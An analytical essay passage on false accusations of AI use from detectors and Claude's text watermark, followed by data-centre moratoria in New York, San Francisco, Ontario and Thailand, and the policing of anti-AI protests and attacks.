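Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University, a private university near New York City, in August 2024. He joined a support programme for students with conditions such as autism, and one of its tutors helped him with a history essay on Christianity and Islam. He submitted the essay on 7 November. FindLaw's *Newby v. Adelphi University*, which reproduces the court's decision, describes what happened next.

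- **17 November:** His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a mark of zero.
- **20 November:** Oelze met Newby and reported him for misconduct. The detection service Turnitin had rated the essay 100 per cent AI-generated. Newby objected in writing the same day and cited two other detectors that had put the chance of AI authorship at zero.
- **3 December:** The university's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, informed Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop.
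- **4 December:** Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. Instead, he said, its system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default unless the student contested the claim again.
- **5 December:** Newby appealed.
- **7 December:** LaCombe, who had issued the original finding, rejected the appeal.

The workshop was a mild penalty, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby's family sued in July 2025 and spent a six-figure sum on the case, Newsday reports. On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding, which she called "without valid basis and devoid of reason", and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She found that the university had denied him an adviser, ignored his evidence and made the appeal meaningless by letting the same person decide it.

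Marber did not rule on who wrote the essay. Adelphi maintained that Oelze had relied on his experience and the essay's content as well as on Turnitin. The results from Newby's two detectors were not strong evidence of innocence either. When one program rates an essay 100 per cent artificial and two others rate it zero, at least one is badly wrong, and a disciplinary panel has no obvious way to tell which.

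Universities in England and Wales have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 their student complaints ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, published summaries of six cases involving alleged AI use and urged universities to consider whether detectors might be biased, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In one case from the ombudsman's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student received a zero after a Turnitin flag and an oral examination. The university had not shown the student its evidence beforehand. Another student admitted to looking up synonyms on Google, and a panel recorded this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI.

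Detecting and punishing suspected AI use in this way is a crackdown. In practice, the accused student often has to prove their innocence, as the boys police stopped in Brighton did.

### How detectors work and why they err

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Some detectors run a finished text through a similar model and measure how predictable each word is. If nearly all the words are predictable, the detector rates the text as probably AI-generated. Other detectors train on large collections of human and machine writing to learn which patterns tend to distinguish the two. Both methods measure only how closely a text resembles machine writing, so they can wrongly flag people who write predictably.

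People writing in a second language tend to use common words and short sentences, which can lead AI detectors to flag their work. In 2023 Stanford researchers tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English examination. On average the detectors misclassified more than 61 per cent of these essays as AI-generated, yet they were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the detectors became much less likely to flag them. The finding is historically important, but the study did not test Turnitin, and detectors have changed since.

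Critics still quote old error rates for AI detectors. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites a 2024 evaluation in which detectors correctly identified only 39.5 per cent of unaltered AI text, and 17.4 per cent after simple changes to disguise it. Turnitin advertises accuracy of at least 96 per cent, depending on the amount and type of text. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors and found that the best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, while an open-source detector did far worse. Universities therefore need error rates for the detector they use, measured on writing like their own students' and updated as AI models change.

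Even a good detector can accuse many innocent people if few students cheat. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90 per cent of those written by AI:

| Essays written by AI | Honest essays wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 33% |

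As these invented numbers illustrate, a student flagged by a detector that is "99 per cent accurate" about honest essays is not necessarily 99 per cent likely to be guilty. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest essays by native speakers and 5 per cent of those by everyone else, an honest non-native speaker would be five times as likely as an honest native speaker to face an accusation.

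Most defenders of detectors say that a flag should only start an inquiry. Grundy, in *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities*, replies that an investigation that begins with a flag alone may be unfair from the start, because the suspicion affects everything that follows. He has a point, since an examiner who has seen a score of 100 per cent may take a student's ordinary hesitation as a sign of guilt. One remedy is to have the student questioned by someone who hasn't seen the score. Some universities have gone further and stopped using Turnitin's AI detector, including the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026.

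### Writers under suspicion

Professional writers face similar accusations, often from amateur detectives online. Luccioni and LaCroix write that authors suspected of using AI have lost book deals, places in literary prizes and jobs, and that suspicion has fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. They add that new authors are at greater risk because they have not yet developed a recognisable style. Luccioni and LaCroix rely on press reports rather than a count of cases, so it is hard to know how common or how unequal these losses are.

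Some authors have been penalized for other people's use of AI. In November 2025 New Zealand's main book awards disqualified two works of fiction because their covers contained AI-generated images. Nobody accused the authors of writing with AI, and their publisher said the covers were finished before the awards adopted their rule on AI.

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions after receiving hundreds of machine-written stories in a few weeks. Editors have to reject such stories quickly and cannot hold a hearing for each one. But a publisher considering whether to cancel a signed contract has time to look at drafts and hear the author's explanation. A writer whose book is dropped has no equivalent of a student code to invoke and usually no ombudsman.

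### Europe's marking rule and Claude's watermark

The European Union's AI Act could make such accusations easier. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, to stop people from mistaking artificial images, recordings and text for authentic ones. Anthropic announced in August 2026, in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, that it would comply by having Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August onwards mark the text they generate. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024.

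The watermark is a slight bias in word choice. iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) explains that where two words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a secret key makes Claude a little more likely to pick one. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can count how often the favoured words appear.

For example, if a text has 200 such choices and each word is equally likely without a watermark, an unmarked text would contain about 100 favoured words. The odds against it containing 130 or more by luck are over 10,000 to one. The method works poorly on short passages because, with only 20 choices, 13 or more favoured words would turn up by luck about one time in eight.

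A watermark is in principle much better evidence than an ordinary detector's score, because the company deliberately added the pattern and can calculate how often it would appear by chance. But Android Authority quotes Anthropic's warning that the key only shows how likely it is that a text "was partly written by Claude". It cannot show that a person wrote the text, or identify text from another company's model.

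The watermark also cannot show what Claude was asked to do. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, fears that people hostile to all AI use will treat the mark as proof of cheating. Europe's code of practice does not require companies to mark text that a model has only corrected or translated, but Anthropic marks such text too. An essay that a student wrote in Korean and had Claude translate could therefore carry the same mark as one copied from Claude's answer. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases that people draft themselves and ask Claude to tidy up.

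Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe, so it is applying the watermark worldwide. Masnick doubts this, since websites routinely vary what they show by country. He is more sympathetic to the decision to mark edited text, because editing would be hard to separate from writing and a light edit leaves few word choices that could contain a watermark.

Masnick also argues that deepfakes never became much of a problem. That may be true of political hoaxes, but the Korean cases show that it is wrong about sexual images. His objection is stronger when he confines it to text. A watermark in an essay doesn't help someone whose classmate has made a fake nude of her, and a determined cheat can switch to a model that doesn't add one. The people a watermark identifies will include many who saw no reason to hide their use of AI.

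The marking duty applies to producers and comes closest to a disclosure rule. Whether it contributes to a crackdown depends largely on who can read the marks. Anthropic plans to release a detection service, and universities that use it will need to ask what a student used Claude for before considering a penalty.

### Institutional failings and enforceable rules

Luccioni and LaCroix think universities have mistaken an institutional problem for a decline in students' morals. Drawing on an earlier paper by LaCroix and a colleague, they argue that universities promote AI and build it into courses while punishing students for using it, and that they reward quick results over learning. Treating each case as individual dishonesty hides these contradictions. King's College London, for example, spent about £35,000 on licences for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot while expelling students for misusing AI.

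A university can supply calculators and still ban them from an arithmetic test, so the contradiction in that example is serious only if students can't tell which uses are allowed. The student who received a zero in the ombudsman's case had used the writing assistant Grammarly and believed that this was permitted for someone writing in a second language. The university dismissed this argument without explaining why.

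The argument about money is stronger. Charles Knight, commenting on Aformeziem's article, calls the take-home essay the mass-produced hamburger of assessment. It is cheap to set and mark, and every secure alternative costs more. Questioning 300 students for ten minutes each would take 50 hours, not counting the time to write up the results. Detection software lets a university keep using the cheap essay, but shifts part of the burden to students it wrongly flags.

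An essay written by a chatbot is still not the student's own work. Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is difficult to be sure that someone has used AI, but that it would be "very counterproductive" if students learned that they could get top grades with it and face no consequences. A university that never enforced its rules would put the students who follow them at a disadvantage. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities, in which 67 per cent of those who used AI in their studies said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to.

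Institutions can enforce rules on AI use without a detector. In another case, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator rejected a complaint from a student who had agreed that a dissertation contained unreferenced AI material. The university had asked students to declare any use of AI, and this student had not done so on the form. Because the panel had a clear rule and an admission, it did not have to guess from the prose whether the student had used AI. Most cheats will not confess, but universities can also ask for notes and drafts, or have students do some of the work under supervision.

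## Data-centre moratoria and the policing of protest

Cities and states can stop companies from building the data centres that AI models run on. Several tried to do so in 2026, when opposition to data centres had become widespread. Police have also arrested some opponents of AI on accusations ranging from blocking an office door to throwing a petrol bomb.

### What governments halted

Luccioni and LaCroix list New York State, San Francisco, Thailand and Hamilton, Ontario, among the places that temporarily halted data-centre construction, but only San Francisco closely fits that description. New York suspended some permits, Thailand apparently made a request, and Hamilton's council voted against a halt.

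New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), the order directs the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. It also covers applications that were still incomplete on that date. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. Local governments may still issue their own permits, so a very large data centre that needed no discretionary approval from the department could go ahead. The legislature had passed a broader bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

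Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, points out that there was little for the order to stop. But developers had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid. San Francisco's planners estimate that a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 25,000 new homes, so 12 gigawatts would supply six million such homes. Developers often ask for connections they never use, so the real demand will be lower, though probably still large.

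San Francisco's supervisors voted unanimously on 6 October for a 45-day moratorium on data centres, to give the city time to study their effects (Hughes, 2026, *San Francisco passes temporary moratorium on data centers as permanent rules eyed*). On 17 November they extended it by ten months and 15 days, again unanimously. It covers data centres of every size. One company has paused its plan to expand a site from nine to 36 megawatts (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Extends Data Center Moratorium, Citing Gaps in Environmental Impact Report*).

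Accounts of the Thai pause differ. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026) reports 166 paused projects, while Stan's *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running* (2026) reports 49. Stan traces the pause to a complaint in Bangkok, which revealed that developers could get permits for data centres as if they were warehouses. A senior planning official later told AFP that the government had only asked the developers of 49 projects to cooperate, according to EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026). If he is right, the pause was closer to the voluntary one that the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted from AI laboratories than to a legal ban.

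Hamilton's councillors rejected a one-year pause by ten votes to six on 15 July. Luccioni and LaCroix seem to have confused the city with Mississauga, also in Ontario, since the article they cite is about a September vote there. The City of Mississauga's *Mississauga moves to pause data centre development* (2026) reports that its council had already told staff to draft a by-law against approving data centres for up to a year. Oakville, a neighbouring town, passed a similar by-law.

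| Place | What officials stopped | For how long | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Some state permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Until the state finishes a study | Utility bills, the grid, water and other natural resources |
| San Francisco | All new data centres | About a year so far | Power supply, pollution, lack of information |
| Mississauga | Approval of data centres and similar projects | Up to a year | Time to review planning rules |
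| Oakville | New data centres | Up to a year, with a possible extension | Noise, vibration, emissions, land use |
| Thailand | 49 or 166 projects, perhaps voluntarily | Until new standards, due in October | Water, power, sites, environment |
| Hamilton | Nothing | | |

### What has to happen before building resumes

Shamann Walton, the supervisor who proposed San Francisco's moratorium, argued for strong precaution. "We need to know what these impacts are," he told Mission Local (2026), and "until we know what that is, it needs to stop."

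Under strong precaution, the producer normally has to supply the missing knowledge, but in these cases governments have taken on most of that work. New York's pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide study of data centres' energy demand, water use, air pollution and noise, and of their effects on disadvantaged communities. The environmental department can then process permits again, perhaps under stricter rules, even if the study does not find that data centres are harmless.

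The order sets no deadline for the study. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) noted that the governor's office described the moratorium in its press release as lasting up to one year, but the order itself contains no such limit. A slow department could therefore prolong the pause by not finishing the study. The order does set dates for related work on connecting large users to the grid, including a technical conference by the end of 2026 and a white paper by 12 February 2027. These dates should at least make it obvious if the state is falling behind.

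San Francisco's planners reported in November that they did not know enough about the city's data centres' electricity and water use or their effects on neighbours. They had examined three standalone facilities but had no complete list of the smaller ones inside other buildings. The city's definition of a data centre dated from 2001. The planners suggested keeping standalone data centres out of residential and commercial areas and making developers assess the effects on nearby communities, but did not recommend for or against allowing more.

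California law lets a city impose such a moratorium only if it finds a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. This puts the formal burden on the city, and Walton's remark before the vote that "we really don't know the impact" is in tension with that requirement. The supervisors did have some evidence. The planners warned that the grid was approaching its transmission capacity, and two of the larger data centres are in Bayview-Hunters Point, where residents have for decades breathed air polluted by trucks, industry and a power plant that closed in 2006. Backup generators at data centres, which usually burn diesel, could add to that pollution.

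A moratorium is stricter than the rules for medicines in that a drug company with good trial results can get its product approved, but a developer with a quiet, clean design cannot build in San Francisco until the moratorium ends. A moratorium is also weaker, because it can expire without anyone having shown that data centres are safe. Provincial law limits how long the Ontario by-laws can last, and the Town of Oakville's *Oakville Council approves Interim Control By-law to support further study* (2026) stresses that the pause is not a permanent prohibition.

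Rudy Gonzalez, who leads San Francisco's construction unions, opposed a permanent ban. He wanted to let developers build if they met enforceable environmental and labour standards and paid for the infrastructure they needed. This would be closer to how governments license medicines, and it seems better than a long blanket halt. But the city first has to write those standards, and the pause is a reasonable time to do it. Speakers at a public hearing doubted his argument about jobs, since a finished data centre employs few people.

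The opponents of Hamilton's pause had similar worries. Mayor Andrea Horwath said it would "hold back Hamilton", whose industry has been declining, and several councillors feared for smaller research data centres. CP24's *Hamilton city council rejects one-year pause on AI data centres* (2026) reports that the city's lawyers had advised that the best-known of these, a project led by McMaster University, would be exempt. The exemption weakens the objection, although it would not have covered a second research proposal. Some councillors also thought a developer might challenge the pause in court. Nrinder Nann, who proposed it, replied that "good projects do not need to be afraid of good rules" and that the city's planning rules had been written without AI data centres in mind.

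### Power and water, or AI itself

Officials justified the pauses almost entirely by what data centres do to their surroundings. According to King's *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026), Hochul spoke of rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources. The Town of Oakville's *Notice of passing of Interim Control By-law 2026-129* (2026) concentrates on noise, vibration, emissions and whether the buildings suit the land around them. These are hazards of the kind Beck described, and a data centre that did no AI work would pose them too.

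Complaints about data centres are fairly easy to check. An inspector can measure the noise at a neighbour's window, and a utility knows how much power a customer draws. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protests and legal action over Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's AI company that relied heavily on on-site gas turbines. Anyone who doubts the neighbours' claims can compare them with air measurements.

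Claims about AI's total energy demand need more care. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that replacing Google's 13.7 billion daily searches with searches by AI agents would take 200 gigawatts, almost half the average load on the American grid. That is about 350 watt-hours per search, enough to run a one-kilowatt microwave oven for 21 minutes. An agent might use that much on a long research task, but simple searches, such as looking up a shop's opening hours, rarely need one. The estimate therefore describes an extreme case and is a poor guide to how much electricity the grid will have to supply.

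The protests mix these concerns with fear of AI itself. On 20 October 2026, demonstrators marched to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and one carried a sign reading "Stop Data Centers". Irreplaceable, one of the groups involved, organized protests across the United States that day to call for a freeze on AI development. Someone carrying such a sign might be worried about electricity bills, jobs or human extinction.

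Luccioni and LaCroix complain that it is often unclear which technology the protesters oppose. The complaint is fair, but political alliances often lack a single target, and the employees who signed the July letter about pacing AI disagreed with one another at least as much. The target matters more when judging whether a moratorium works. A halt in Bayview can directly spare the neighbourhood additional diesel fumes. It will do almost nothing to slow AI, because the expansion on hold there is only 27 megawatts, while the largest companies build data centres of more than 100 megawatts and can put them elsewhere.

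Slowing AI would require a broader measure, such as the national moratorium on data centres above 20 megawatts that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in June. According to Mission Local, the proposal was unlikely to advance in Congress. Even a national moratorium would let companies build abroad and keep training models in their existing data centres.

McMaster's vice-president of research, Gianni Parise, blamed the dispute in Hamilton partly on "misinformation" and people confusing separate issues. He said the university's project was for analytical and predictive science rather than "generative consumer AI". This might reassure someone who dislikes chatbots, but it has no bearing on whether the cooling fans keep neighbours awake.

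Luccioni and LaCroix also say that recent polls show most Americans oppose building data centres, but the title of the Gallup poll they cite refers only to AI data centres "in their area". People can object to a data centre near their home and still want their country to have plenty of them, which is how many people feel about airports.

### Marches, blockades and attacks

In late 2025 an essay in New Humanist, a British magazine, observed that fear of superintelligence had led to very little public protest, and called AI safety activism "almost monastic". That changed quickly, with marches in 2026. Most of the opposition described so far has been peaceful and legal. Hundreds of Hamilton residents wrote to the council in favour of a pause, and others demonstrated outside its chamber. After his side lost the vote, Nick Tsergas, who ran a campaign website, said supporters would keep "participating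 constructively".

Some activists have broken the law without hurting anyone. Stop AI, a group from the San Francisco area that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested several of its members. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office representing them walked on stage during a public talk by Sam Altman and subpoenaed him as a witness. The activists welcomed a trial, saying it would be the first time a jury had to consider whether AI might cause human extinction.

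Other opponents have damaged property. Luccioni and LaCroix mention activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam in July 2026. They also mention vandalism at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, shortly before an AI summit in the city that September. The graffiti included the words "BURN THE DATA CENTERS".

Luccioni and LaCroix object that the media sometimes describe such damage as physical violence. They are right about graffiti, even when its message is threatening. But an acid-filled balloon that misses a wall can burn a builder or a guard, so whether the Amsterdam attack should be called violent depends on who was nearby and what the activists knew about them.

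The most serious cases involve threats or attacks against people. WIRED reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after learning that a man previously associated with Stop AI might want to hurt them. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence and that the man was no longer a member. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home and then threatening OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, condemned the attack.

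### Ordinary enforcement or a crackdown?

These arrests are not good evidence of a crackdown in Cohen's sense. Police would also arrest people who blocked the doors of a bank, and trying to burn down an occupied house is a serious crime whatever the motive. Criminal law in Canada and the Netherlands already covers deliberate damage to property, so the authorities in Montréal and Amsterdam needed no new powers. But these few incidents, most of them in one city, are also too little evidence to rule out a crackdown, because they do not show how police elsewhere treat people who protest against AI.

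Cohen's three marks suggest what to look for:

- **Diffusion:** Police would begin watching people who had only marched or written letters, or agencies with no connection to an incident would join the response.
- **Escalation:** Courts would punish activists who blocked an AI company's door more severely than people who blocked other doors.
- **Innovation:** The authorities would stretch their powers or create new ones. Since 2017, for example, more than a dozen American states have raised the penalties for trespassing at "critical infrastructure" such as pipelines. A legislature could do the same for data centres.

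Heavier penalties for offences at data centres would need careful judgement. They are easy to defend for sabotage, because a data centre may run a hospital's records and cutting its power could endanger patients, but hard to defend for standing in the driveway with a banner. A law that used the same words for both would let officials treat disruptive protesters as saboteurs.

A crackdown on protesters would also reverse the pattern in Cohen's book, where alarmed traders wanted the police to act against the Mods and Rockers. Here the police would be acting against the people who raised the alarm. Protesters could still become folk devils, but to people who regard opposition to AI, rather than AI itself, as the threat. They would fit that role better than a technology company does, since most have little power.

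An essay in *New Humanist* raised almost the opposite concern, warning that a government frightened of superintelligence might use emergency powers and suspend ordinary freedoms, with either the AI or the companies building it as the folk devil. As an example of where frustration might lead, it claimed that Eliezer Yudkowsky had floated airstrikes on rogue data centres if international regulation failed. This is slightly wrong. In his 2023 essay, Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to use such strikes to enforce an international agreement. State force of this kind is frightening, but he was not calling for activists to attack buildings.

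The moratoria give little support to that fear. Councillors and a governor stopped some construction, mostly for a limited time, and developers in Ontario can appeal to a tribunal. None of this required suspending a civil liberty. The pauses may even make attacks less likely, if residents who can win a vote at City Hall see less reason to break the law. However, the attack on Altman's home suggests that a planning vote would not satisfy everyone.

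The same person can also encounter both responses. Someone who spoke in favour of San Francisco's moratorium at a hearing on Monday and blocked OpenAI's door on Tuesday would have influenced a law and risked arrest over the same concern. The police would be responding to the blocked door, but a police file that also recorded what she had said at the hearing would be evidence of a crackdown.
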